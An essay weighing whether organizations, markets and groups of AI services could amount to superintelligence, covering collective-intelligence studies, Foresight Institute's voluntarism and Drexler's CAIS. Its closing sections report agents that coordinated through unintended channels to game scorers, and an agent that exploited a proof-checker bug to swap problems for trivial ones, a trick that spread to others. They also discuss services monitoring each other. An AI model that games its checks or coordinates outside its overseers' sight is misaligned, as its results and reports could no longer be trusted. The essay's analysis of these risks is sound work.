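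Both sides can cite Kasparov's game against the World. Fifty thousand people lost to one man, but they played far better than most of them could have played alone, and Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. The World had handicaps unrelated to intelligence. Kasparov had the white pieces and could read his opponents' discussions, and a plurality vote is a crude way to choose between carefully analysed lines. It was also only one game. The safest conclusion is that good organization raised the group well above its average member, but not far enough above its best members to beat the champion.

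Playing chess well does not require a single mind. Two years earlier Kasparov had lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue, which used 480 special-purpose chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. The chips divided the search among themselves, as the World's players tried to do, but they could share results almost instantly and in a form the others could use directly, whereas people have to explain their ideas in words. So whether a problem can be split into parts depends partly on how well the workers communicate. A reader of AISafety.info's article similarly argued that sufficiently clever organization of human-level minds might achieve depth as well as breadth. This seems possible in principle, but no human organization has come close.

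### Parallel and serial problems

Other problems are hard to split however well the workers communicate, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Computer engineers use a formula for this, named after Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a project takes one person *T* days, of which a fraction *s* is a chain of dependent steps, and that the rest divides perfectly among *n* people. The project then takes

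*T*(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) days.

If *T* is 1,000 days and *s* is 5%, the chain takes 50 days. A hundred people need 59.5 days and a thousand people need about 51. Hiring more people can't bring the total below 50 days, and the formula leaves out the time people spend explaining things to each other.

A machine that thought ten times as fast as a person would finish the chain in five days. Ten copies of it, which together do as much thinking per day as a hundred people, would finish the project in 14.5 days. They would finish sooner than the hundred people only because part of the project can't be divided. If all of it could be done in parallel, both groups would take the same time.

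Organizations sometimes appear to escape this limit because they have planned ahead. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop that stops someone from stealing chewing gum as quickly as an individual would. The shop can do this because the company worked out, months earlier, the procedures and incentives that put a guard by the door. If the thief does something nobody planned for, the response will be only as fast and clever as the guard.

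### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Psychologists have tried to measure collective intelligence in small groups. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounts for much of the variation in individual scores. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups, studying 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first experiment, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing limited resources. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups. It also predicted how well a group would play checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation for the members' average intelligence was 0.19, which was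 not statistically significant.

A second experiment with 152 groups gave a similar result. Across the two studies, groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse when a few people did most of the talking.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disputed this in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017). They reanalysed the original data along with data from later studies and found that a general factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suggested that some groups had not tried very hard, which would make scores on unrelated tasks look connected. In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested the theory on 312 people and found that the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and that turn-taking made no difference.

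In *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (2021), Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a robust factor, and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than the members' individual skill does. This is the largest body of evidence, though it comes partly from the researchers who proposed the factor. The factor probably exists, but it is less clear how much it reflects something beyond the members' own ability.

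This dispute matters less than it might seem for the question about superintelligence, because the factor compares groups with other groups. A reliable factor would mean that some teams are good at many things, but not that a team beats its best member.

In *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues tested whether groups can do better on a logical puzzle than their best member would alone. Participants had to work out which of ten letters stood for which digit by proposing sums in letters and seeing the answers, also in letters. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than the best of an equal number of people working separately. But groups of five did no better than groups of three, which suggests that adding people soon stops helping when everyone works on the same chain of reasoning.

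### Thinking that takes generations

Civilization can also handle serial problems by spreading them over many lifetimes, with each generation starting where the last one stopped. This only works if people pass on what they know without losing it, and some anthropologists think that depends on the size of the population.

Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in a population of *N*. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a few turn out better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

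−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Larger populations have more lucky copies, so skill can accumulate. Below a threshold population size, it decays. The threshold is about 620 people if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 for a harder skill with α nine times β.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, a few thousand people lived there with one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded. They had no bone tools, although archaeologists have found some in older layers. Henrich argues that the island had too few people to preserve its harder skills.

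Other researchers disagree. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanian tools may have been adequate for the way Tasmanians lived, in which case the model isn't needed to explain the loss. Krist Vaesen and colleagues, in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), objected that real people don't all learn from the single best expert in the population, and that data on hunter-gatherers mostly don't show the predicted link between numbers and tools.

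Better support comes from the Pacific, where islands make populations easier to count. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010). Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Ten societies is a small sample, and the pattern has exceptions, such as the Trobriand Islands, which had 8,000 people but only 19 kinds of tool.

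Maxime Derex and colleagues tested Henrich's mechanism in the laboratory in *Experimental Evidence for the Influence of Group Size on Cultural Complexity* (2013). Players of a computer game watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then made their own in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, where they could learn from what other members had made. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both skills. The results support the mechanism, but they cannot show what happened in Tasmania, and the game compressed generations of learning into one sitting.

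More contact isn't always better, however. *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) found that when everyone could see everyone else's work, groups of six tended to converge on one line of development and miss discoveries that required combining two. Groups with looser connections kept more variety and got further. Defenders of decentralization can cite this result, but players in both experiments copied from each other without paying, so neither experiment tested trade. They are evidence that group size and connections matter, but not that voluntary exchange does.

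### Different verdicts for different systems

Corporations are superhuman at work that can be divided among many people. They do better than markets when the parts must fit together closely, since a manager can tell two teams to make their components match without either team negotiating a contract. Someone still has to decide how to divide the work, and that decision may be only as good as the few people who make it. Arbital likens corporate strategy to Go rather than aircraft design, because a company is usually strategically dumber than its smartest employee. This seems right, but Arbital offers no data, and the better strategy is easy to see after a company has failed.

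A market does even less thinking in the ordinary sense, because nobody in it has to consider the whole problem. But it is good at combining many separate judgments into a price. Arbital notes that the stock price of a large company often falls right after the company does something stupid. Investors as a group recognize the mistake, but that doesn't stop the company from making it. Few individuals can reliably beat such prices, so a large market is probably superhuman at this narrow task. However, a price can't convey a long argument, and no market has proved a theorem, although a market can pay many people to work on one.

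Paying more people to try also improves the chance of finding someone exceptional, but each additional person helps less. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand people will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only about 4.9. A large market can find an Einstein sooner than a small town can, but it can't find anyone beyond the human range.

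Civilization has the strongest claim, because it includes all the firms and markets and can also work on a problem for centuries. Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* uses the early twenty-first century as its baseline. But world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, and on that basis alone he thought today's collective intelligence could count as approaching superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. He also suggested that language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, had given boosts so large that another of the same size would produce a collective superintelligence today. In a 1998 paper, he had excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

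The definition in *From AGI to ASI*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It must also work perhaps ten times faster. A group that size is roughly an entire research field or a large corporation, so no existing firm would qualify, because it would have to outperform a group like itself by a wide margin. Civilization as a whole is much larger than this group but far worse coordinated.

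A machine could therefore pass this test and still gain a lot from the rest of the world. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent only if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They decided against it, partly because people would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. But the stricter definition is more relevant to the capability claim, since a network has little to offer a member who does just as well without it.

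## Why would a network of voluntary exchange serve its members?

A civilization can be capable without serving its members, but Duettmann, Miller and Peterson think it tends to serve them when people can refuse what harms them. They argue this in *4. SKIM THE MANUAL*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, using two players, Alice and Bob, who each rank the possible futures by their own preferences.

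Some futures would raise Alice and Bob's total well-being but leave Bob worse off. If Alice announces that she will gain more than Bob will lose, Bob will resist. Alice will expect this, so each has a reason to strike first. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson call this a Hobbesian trap. They also doubt that anyone could add up the well-being of very different minds, so the total may be meaningless if one of the players is an AI. A Pareto-preferred change avoids both problems because nobody prefers the old situation. Neither player has a reason to fight, and there is no loss to Bob to weigh against Alice's gain.

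People usually accept only trades they expect to benefit them, so accepted trades tend to be Pareto-preferred. This argument extends from one trade to a whole civilization only if most trades are independent of each other. Suppose Carol and Dave live somewhere else and have never heard of Alice and Bob. If their trade doesn't affect Alice and Bob, the two trades together benefit four people. When billions of people make such trades, repeating the good ones and dropping the bad ones, civilization gradually moves in a direction its members like. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson call this paretotropism.

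Alice and Bob can benefit from exchange without agreeing on what a good future looks like. In the revised opening chapter, *1. Meet the Players*, Duettmann suggests that once minds differ enough, designers may have only revealed preferences to go on, meaning the goals that a player's choices imply. She also expects people with very different goals to want many of the same things, since a longer life leaves more time to pursue any goal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the same observation but warns that agreement on health, wealth and autonomy is weak evidence of shared final values, because these goods are useful for almost anything. This isn't an objection to voluntarists, who don't need shared final values, but today's agreement could weaken once people have plenty of these goods and start competing over what to do with them.

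### Why people would keep the rule

The argument assumes that people leave each other free to refuse. Schelling used a game to show how people can settle on a rule without discussing it. Two players each write down a claim to part of $100. If the claims total $100 or less, each player gets what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. Most people would claim $50, because they expect the other player to find an even split obvious.

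The best analogy that Duettmann, Miller and Peterson offer for voluntarism as a Schelling point is the U.S. Constitution. Each political side would like to rewrite it, but both fear what a constitutional convention might produce, so it survives. Defenders of voluntarism think it can survive for the same reason, and they worry that exceptions to it will set precedents. For example, 35 national emergencies declared under a 1976 law were in force by 2020, and presidents renewed each one every year.

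In the $100 game, once both players expect an even split, neither can gain by claiming more, but a thief in a society that respects property can gain quite a lot. The defenders' warning that force weakens the norm gives a pickpocket little reason to stop, because one pickpocket barely affects the norm and most of the harm falls on other people. Small players therefore need something like police to restrain them, as well as a norm. The argument from precedent works best for players whose conduct everyone watches, such as large states, as long as they are not so strong that they can do without the norm's protection. In Foresight Institute's *10. ITERATE THE GAME*, the book's last chapter, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson accept that the physical enforcement and property regime they recommend depart from the spontaneous order they started with.

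### Safety without a goal

They also think civilization's lack of a utility function makes it safer, partly because any single goal may turn out to be bad. *1. Meet the Players* first makes this point about individual minds. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, pictured the mind as many simple agents with conflicting preferences. Hanson calculated that if people's moods changed every month, and any suicidal month were fatal, living to 83 would take about a thousand months in a row without one. People survive because other parts of the mind hold the suicidal part back. A civilization whose members want different things has similar protection against one member's terrible idea, which a machine that ran the world by one utility function would lack.

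They also aim lower than an optimizer would, trying to avoid the worst outcomes before they try to reach the best. Foresight Institute calls this "depessimizing". People who fail to solve a shared problem voluntarily are stuck with a mediocre arrangement, but someone who solves it by force may destroy an institution whose purpose nobody had understood and start a fight.

This is a good argument against giving one agent unchecked power, even an agent whose goals are nearly right, but a weaker argument that civilization is safe. Members with conflicting goals can't restrain each other when they all push in the same bad direction. In an arms race, for example, states all build more weapons even though none of them wants the race, and no one controls the whole system enough to change its course.

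The last chapter contains an example of such a drift. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson expect unregulated competition to push most activity towards subsistence, because whoever uses resources most efficiently will do most of the work. They argue that this need not involve suffering. If the most efficient work needs no conscious mind, nobody suffers, and if it does need one, miserable workers have no advantage over happy ones. They also expect pockets of surplus to survive, perhaps far larger than today's whole world. Even so, a future in which most activity benefits nobody fits poorly with the claim that the system serves its members.

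### What the historical record supports

Defenders of the alignment claim say that outcomes have already been getting better through history. According to Foresight Institute, violence caused from under 5% to about 60% of deaths in the prehistoric and non-state societies that researchers have studied, while international violence caused 0.04% of deaths worldwide in 2007. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 about one in ten did. The number of people in extreme poverty fell from 2 billion in the early 1980s to 735 million in 2015, even as the population grew.

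The figures on violence aren't directly comparable, because the 2007 figure leaves out murder. Murder accounts for a little under 1% of deaths worldwide, so including it greatly narrows the gap with older societies, though most of them still look far more violent. The figures also end before the recent wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. Foresight Institute acknowledges another doubt, which it attributes to Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, that major wars seem to happen about once a century, so the peace between great powers since 1945 may just be a gap between two of them.

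Even if the trends are real, it's unclear that voluntary exchange caused them. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson think it did. In their account, cooperation became a better strategy than violence, which gave people a reason to learn what others wanted, and this eventually grew into empathy. That is plausible, but they compare societies without states to a world full of states, which is the natural comparison for showing that governments reduce violence. Steven Pinker, whose *The Better Angels of Our Nature* they cite for the decline in violence, credits both commerce and states that monopolize force. Literacy, another of their examples, rose largely through compulsory schooling.

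The fall in global poverty is better evidence. China accounts for most of it since the early 1980s, and China's growth took off after the government let farmers sell part of their harvest and allowed private businesses. But the same government restricted where people could live and how many children they could have. So China is good evidence that more freedom to trade makes people richer, but it doesn't show that people need a generally voluntary order to get richer.

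### A trade that harms someone else

The alignment claim requires more than benefits to the people who make a deal. Suppose a dye factory can make a batch of cloth for $60, and a shop values it at $100. They agree on $80, so each gains $20. But the dye runs into a river and costs a fisher downstream $50 in lost catch.

| | Dye works | Shop | Fisher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cloth | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
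| The works sells the cloth | +$20 | +$20 | −$50 | −$10 |
| The fisher pays the works $45 not to make it | +$45 | $0 | −$45 | $0 |

Everyone who had a say agreed to the sale, but it left the three people $10 worse off in total. If the damage had been $30, the sale would have left them $10 better off in total, but it still wouldn't have been Pareto-preferred, because someone would have been worse off.

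Defenders of voluntary exchange would first suggest a contract in which the fisher pays the works not to make the cloth. The shop would pay up to $100 for the cloth, which would give the works a $40 profit, so the fisher may have to offer slightly more than $40. Paying $45 is better for the fisher than losing $50, and it prevents the wasteful sale. But the fisher is still $45 poorer than if the works had never existed, and other factories now have a reason to threaten pollution.

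Suppose instead that the fisher has a right to clean water. The works would have to buy permission to pollute, but the fisher would want at least $50 for it, and the works and the shop together would pay at most $40. So the works makes no cloth, and the fisher loses nothing. Coase argued in 1960 that when bargaining is easy, people will avoid the waste whoever holds the right. But who pays depends on who holds the right, and bargaining can't settle who holds it.

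Bargaining often has high transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. If a sale costs 500 people downstream ten cents each, none of them will spend an afternoon negotiating to save ten cents. But if all 500 had a right to refuse, any one of them could block a sale that does far more good than harm. Foresight Institute admits that it would be extraordinarily difficult to design a way for 7 billion people to find each other, bargain and enforce the result.

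For shared resources, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson recommend polycentric rules, which are made by several independent decision-making bodies. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such arrangements. In the Swiss canton of Valais, everyone in a community may take water from common streams in return for a few days of maintenance work a year. This rule deals with third parties by making them members. Foresight Institute points out that it works there partly because the communities are small and mountains keep outsiders away. Such a rule is harder to apply to carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, because nobody can expel a country that skips its share of the work.

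Exchange can still help once a government sets a limit. Foresight Institute credits competition and digitalization with the fall in sulphur dioxide pollution, but in the United States a law also capped power stations' emissions from 1995 and let companies trade permits under the cap. Trading helped companies find the cheapest cuts, which was possible only because the law had created the permits.

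### Starting points and needs

Whether a trade is voluntary depends on who owned what beforehand. Foresight Institute accepts that voluntarism doesn't supply a framework of rights, so what counts as voluntary depends on the rights people negotiate. People now treat control over their own bodies as non-negotiable, but nobody has settled who owns resources in space, and there is no single obvious way to decide.

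Insisting on Pareto-preferred changes protects whatever people already have. The abolition of slavery made slaveholders worse off by their own standards, so it wasn't Pareto-preferred. Britain paid them £20 million in compensation and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that slavery was never voluntary, so the rule forbids slavery, not its abolition. But this reply relies on a right to one's own body that doesn't come from exchange. The rule gives much less guidance about land and money that people have because of their ancestors' conquests or their own luck.

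Duettmann, Miller and Peterson want to avoid very lopsided starting points because future players should expect to do better by keeping the system than by trying to overthrow it. This gives some protection to those who could plausibly overthrow it, but not to those too weak to try.

Voluntary exchange can also leave people in need with very little. If someone takes a terrible job to avoid hunger, the exchange still counts as voluntary and as an improvement, even if the employer keeps nearly all the gain. Foresight Institute says that a right to cooperate is meaningful only alongside a right not to cooperate. A hungry person has the right to refuse the job, but would go hungry by using it.

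People sometimes turn down deals that would benefit them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. People often reject very unequal offers. *1. Meet the Players* treats this as a limit on what humans can achieve by cooperating. A reader replied that rejection makes sense, because someone who always accepts one token out of ten may never receive a better offer, and that voluntary cooperation therefore isn't always the same as Pareto-preferred change. Duettmann agreed, and wrote that people should uphold voluntary cooperation "whether or not it leads to pareto-preferred outcomes". She called the fact that it often does a very nice additional feature. This is a big concession, because it makes preventing fights the main reason to uphold voluntary cooperation, and benefit to the members only a usual result.

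Need can force people to accept bad terms, and the defenders' best answer to this is competition. A worker with ten possible employers can refuse nine of them, and new institutions can draw people away from bad ones. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson illustrate this with American universities. Students want prestigious degrees because employers look for them, and employers look for them because such hires are easy to defend to a boss, whether or not the students learned anything. The Thiel Fellowship persuaded promising students to leave good universities for a prestigious entrepreneurship programme. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson add that failed attempts to replace an institution are useful, because a failure may mean that the old institution had a purpose its critics missed.

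However, the fellows had already won places at good universities and could still use this to impress people. The new institution relied on the old one's admissions process, and the people it helped already had good alternatives. Competition does much less for someone with only one employer within reach.

### Trades people accept but shouldn't

The alignment claim has to cover trades with AIs as well as with other people. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that even unaligned AIs may well benefit humans if the AIs have legal rights. They could get jobs and trade their labour for property, and both sides would gain from specialization. A reader of the revised AI chapter of *Gaming the Future* objected that trades with a superintelligent AI need not be improvements in the ordinary sense, because humans make systematic mistakes.

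Suppose someone judges 95 out of every 100 offers correctly and wrongly accepts the other five. She will do fine with an ordinary seller, who doesn't know which five she gets wrong. A seller who could predict her mistakes, as casinos already do in a crude way, would make only those five offers, and she would accept them all.

Defining people's interests as whatever they choose would avoid the problem, but it would make every accepted trade, including a successful swindle, good for them by definition. If "better by their own standards" instead means what people would endorse once they understood the deal, the alignment claim is worth making, but it can be false.

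Experience corrects some mistakes. People who buy bad bread go elsewhere next time. Experience works poorly for pensions and other things that people choose rarely and whose results take decades to appear. A trader that kept finding new mistakes to exploit could also stay ahead of people learning from the old ones.

AI advisers might help people negotiate and understand contracts better. Foresight Institute describes an assistant that shows both parties possible contract terms, asks them to rate each one, and suggests a package that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. In a comment on the second of Duettmann's revised chapters, Nathan Helm-Burger thought language models would soon be able to explain complex legal documents to people individually.

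The reader who raised the problem of mistakes also anticipated this kind of solution, arguing that anyone who could reliably detect which trades are good for people would have solved key parts of the alignment problem that voluntarism was supposed to avoid. That seems right for an adviser that overrules its clients, but an adviser can do a lot without a theory of what is good for people. It can find hidden fees, or report that most customers who signed a similar contract regretted it. A bad adviser also harms only its own clients, who may be able to switch, whereas everyone would have to live with a singleton's mistakes.

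The harder problem is that an adviser may need to be about as clever as the trader it is meant to see through. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. A person who hired a superhuman adviser would face this difficulty before bargaining began. So advisers will probably help most with ordinary contracts and least against the traders people have most reason to fear.

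## Could AI services do the work of a single superhuman mind?

Advice is one of many jobs that AI could do for people under contract. If enough of these limited services could together do everything a single superhuman mind could, nobody would need to build such a mind, and AI could enter the economy much as any other supplier does. Miller and Drexler first worked out a version of this idea in 1988, when they proposed running software as a market. Drexler's 2019 report relies less on trade and more on how engineers build AI.

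### Software that pays its way

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler start from a problem that arose when programs grew too big for one person to plan. One part of a program would often change data that another part relied on. Programmers had already partly solved this by dividing software into objects, which are bundles of code and data that other objects can use only by sending messages. This rule, called encapsulation, amounts to a property right, since each object controls its own contents.

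Miller and Drexler wanted to extend the rule to the machine. A common kind of operating system gives every running program an equal turn on the processor, so a program can get more time by starting copies of itself. In an agoric system, somebody owns the processor time and the memory, and each copy has to pay for its share like any other program.

The system also restricts which objects can communicate. An object can reach another only if it created that object, its own creator gave it access, or another object with access passed it on. A secure computer can thus make impossible some kinds of theft that human law mostly punishes afterwards. This protection matters for the market because authors would earn little from objects that anyone could copy.

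Suppose an engineer asks a design service to improve a metal bracket. The service needs a strength calculation, so it hires a modelling program with a good reputation. A newcomer without a reputation could post a cash bond, which it would lose if its work were bad. The modelling program needs a table of material properties, which it gets through an agent that specializes in tables. The agent picks a layout that suits the current prices of memory and processor time. The table pays rent for its memory. The modelling program bids for processor time in an auction, and its bid rises automatically until it wins. The payments might look like this, with made-up prices in cents.

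| Object | Pays the machine's owner | Pays other objects | Charges | Left for its author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of materials | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Modeller | 6 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| Design service | 1 | 11 | 15 | 3 |

The engineer pays 15 cents, of which 8 go to the owner of the machine and 7 to the three authors.

Prices also let services make decisions that a programmer would otherwise have to make in advance, such as whether the modeller should keep its result in case someone asks for it again. Recalculating the result costs 8 cents, so if the modeller expects five requests an hour, it is worth paying up to 40 cents an hour in memory rent to keep it. When memory gets scarce and the rent rises above that, the modeller deletes the result without knowing why memory is scarce, just as the firms in the tin market cut back without hearing about the flood.

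Miller and Drexler thought that charging for each use would also change what software people write. If programs are sold by the copy, one that contains five programs by other people has to cost at least as much as all five together, even for a customer who wants only one of them. If customers pay for each use, small reusable parts become worth selling. Specialists could put their knowledge into software objects and sell the answers while keeping the knowledge private.

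Miller and Drexler didn't expect every object to trade. For small enough objects, the bookkeeping would take more computation than the work itself, so objects would group into "firms" that run on instructions. They pictured "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They thought nobody had yet built an agoric system because of this overhead and because better programming tools had let a few people manage ever larger programs without a market.

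The islands have turned out to be very large. Charging by use is now normal, and companies protect their code by keeping it on their own machines, one of two methods Miller and Drexler suggested. In 2009 Amazon began selling spare computing capacity to whoever bid enough, but in 2017 it replaced the bidding with prices that change more slowly. Objects within one company's software still rarely pay each other. Payment between programs has caught on mainly among strangers, as on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs. An Ethereum user pays for every step of computation that a request sets off, including steps in other people's programs, but the people who wrote those programs get none of that fee.

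The agoric proposal also leaves open where new objects come from. Miller and Drexler expected people to write most of them, at least at first. Such a market could combine human knowledge very well, but the speed at which people write programs would limit how far it could surpass people.

### Services that build services

Drexler removed this limit in his 2019 report by treating the development of new services as a service. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, typically with bounded results, resources and time. His standard example is a superhuman translator, which might know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology but would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and would then be finished. He argues that making such a system better at its task would also keep it on that task, because any computation it spent on something else, such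 as planning world domination, would be wasted.

Unlike a person, an AI service doesn't have to learn while it works. Engineers can collect the experience of many copies, use it to train a new version centrally, then test and release that version. Each released version can stay fixed while in use.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads an unusual kind of scan. One service asks the doctors what they need, and another proposes designs. Others train the program, try to make it fail and monitor it in use. Each of these jobs has an end. The hospital gets a new capability, but none of the services that built it has changed.

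AI research consists of jobs like these, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips. If AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too, and the services that do the research can then use the improved methods. In his 2019 summary of the report, the AI researcher Rohin Shah called this recursive technological improvement, as opposed to recursive self-improvement, in which one system rewrites itself.

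Drexler concludes that a collection of AI services can have general intelligence even if no single service does. He equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities, which the collection has as a whole. He adds that "comprehensive" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) covers as much as "general" in AGI, so a single agent could not offer anything the services lack. This makes part of his conclusion true by definition, since a *comprehensive* set of services includes whatever an agent might do. The important questions are whether people can build such a set from bounded services, and whether it would cost more than building an agent.

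He also rejects the assumption that a group of rational agents must act as one agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing a utility function. But a program that acts only once makes no choices that could conflict, so it meets the conditions trivially. And a group can fail to meet the conditions even if all its members meet them. Suppose three services vote on designs X, Y and Z. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, the group prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No utility function can rank the designs that way. A group of services therefore need not behave like a single agent, though it still might.

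Drexler thinks separate services would be easier to control than one agent, because some can propose plans while others compete to find faults in them, but he does not claim that they would be safe. He expects people to build AGI agents eventually unless somebody actively prevents it, and services would make such agents easier to build. He sees "no bright line" between services and agents. Services could also help malicious people, or interact and together produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

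He thinks automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralization, so one company or government could own all the services. CAIS is therefore an alternative to a single superhuman agent, but it doesn't rule out a singleton. CAIS alone isn't enough for Duettmann, Miller and Peterson's argument, which depends on participants who can refuse to cooperate with each other.

### Would agents outcompete services?

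The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against a similar idea, building AI that only answers questions and leaves every action to people, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents would outcompete such AI partly because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also expected agents to think better, because the skill of choosing good actions helps them choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up.

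CAIS can accommodate much of the second reason, since development services can choose the data and designs. It also allows agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. Drexler answers the first reason by distinguishing tactics from strategy. He accepts that armies and companies will hand over decisions that depend on speed, but he sees little pressure to hand over strategic ones, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate the advice. That's plausible for a decision that a board makes once a year, but less so for a project that needs thousands of medium-sized decisions a week, each depending on the last.

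Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, accepted in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that specialized services might come first, but doubted that they would stay competitive with more general agents. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) he gave the example of running a large company. Few people have done this and the results take years to appear, so there is too little data to train a service directly on the job of chief executive. Ngo expected AI to get good at such work by learning general skills on other tasks and applying them. A developer who trains AI this way ends up with a system that can do many jobs, even if no one planned it.

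An organization can also pursue open-ended goals when each of its parts has only a limited task. Every employee of a tobacco company may have tasks that end within a week, while the company tries to keep growing for a century. Drexler recognizes that acquiring resources would only get in a service's way, but that the organizations using services would naturally pursue them. His proposal addresses the worry that a highly intelligent component must seek power, but not the ambitions of whoever assembles the components.

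Scott Alexander used physical machines to illustrate the proposal's prediction in his 2019 review on Slate Star Codex. A human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines because each works better without the others' parts. He thought AI might develop the same way, so that a service that runs election campaigns couldn't design a rocket.

### The forecast against the record

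Machine intelligence hasn't become specialized in the way that cars and cranes are. Anyone can ask the same chatbot about a campaign and a rocket. Drexler said in 2023 that he had envisioned specialized systems, and that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a unified system would be harder to build. He also thought general agents had been easier to achieve than he had expected. He still thought people would use general models in focused roles, because such models are easy to adapt to a task.

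According to Genewein and colleagues, developers now build these models by training one large network to predict text, training it further on selected data and practice tasks, and then giving it tools and time to reason. Over the past year, the later stages have begun to use at least as much computing power as the first. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This supports Gwern's prediction that developers would train AI to act because acting is useful.

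CAIS was more accurate about how AI improves. Most models in use have fixed parameters, as Drexler predicted, and developers improve them by training new versions. AI also contributes to AI research without any system rewriting itself. As examples, Genewein and colleagues cite automated searches for better network designs, help with chip design, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that finds new algorithms by having a language model write and revise programs. However, fixed parameters are partly a limitation that researchers haven't overcome. Many are trying to build models that keep learning from their work, and if they succeed, the separation between learning and doing will weaken.

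Long-running agents are harder to assess. Genewein and colleagues cite the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This goes far beyond anything people called a service in 2019, but the task has a clear end, so it fits Drexler's definition. Customers seem to buy mostly bounded tasks like this one.

But a bounded task doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. In several incidents in 2026, developers gave groups of agents a goal, an automatic scorer and a lot of computing power. When the obvious methods failed, the agents began coordinating to find other methods, sometimes through channels nobody had meant to open. Genewein and colleagues don't think these were isolated bugs. The incidents count against the claim that optimizing a system for its task keeps it within the task. If breaking the rules raises the score, training rewards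 it rather than discouraging it as a distraction.

Drexler's other safeguard, having services check each other, has mixed support. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated mathematics conference tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected unprompted, tried to alert the organizers, and then staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheaters or stop the conference. So the critics Drexler wanted can appear without being designed, but they need someone to act on their objections.

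### Superintelligence by committee

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general ability might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally intelligent alone. They propose keeping such agents inside controlled markets with audits and reputations, which is close to what Miller and Drexler wanted in 1988.

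Genewein and 13 colleagues, including the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which don't exclude each other. These are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, AI that improves AI, and group formation. For group formation, they cite Drexler's report and suggest that superintelligence could emerge from a market in AI services, with auctions and prices directing the work. It could also emerge from fully automated corporations, which might have aims different from those of any agent inside them.

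Genewein and colleagues regard central direction and markets as equally possible. Human organizations need layers of managers partly because one person can talk to only a few others. An AI chief executive could in principle talk to every employee at once, and the employees could all be copies of it. Genewein and colleagues say the question is less which arrangement will win than which will arise in which situations. The group route may therefore not be evidence for a decentralized order, because the group could be centrally directed.

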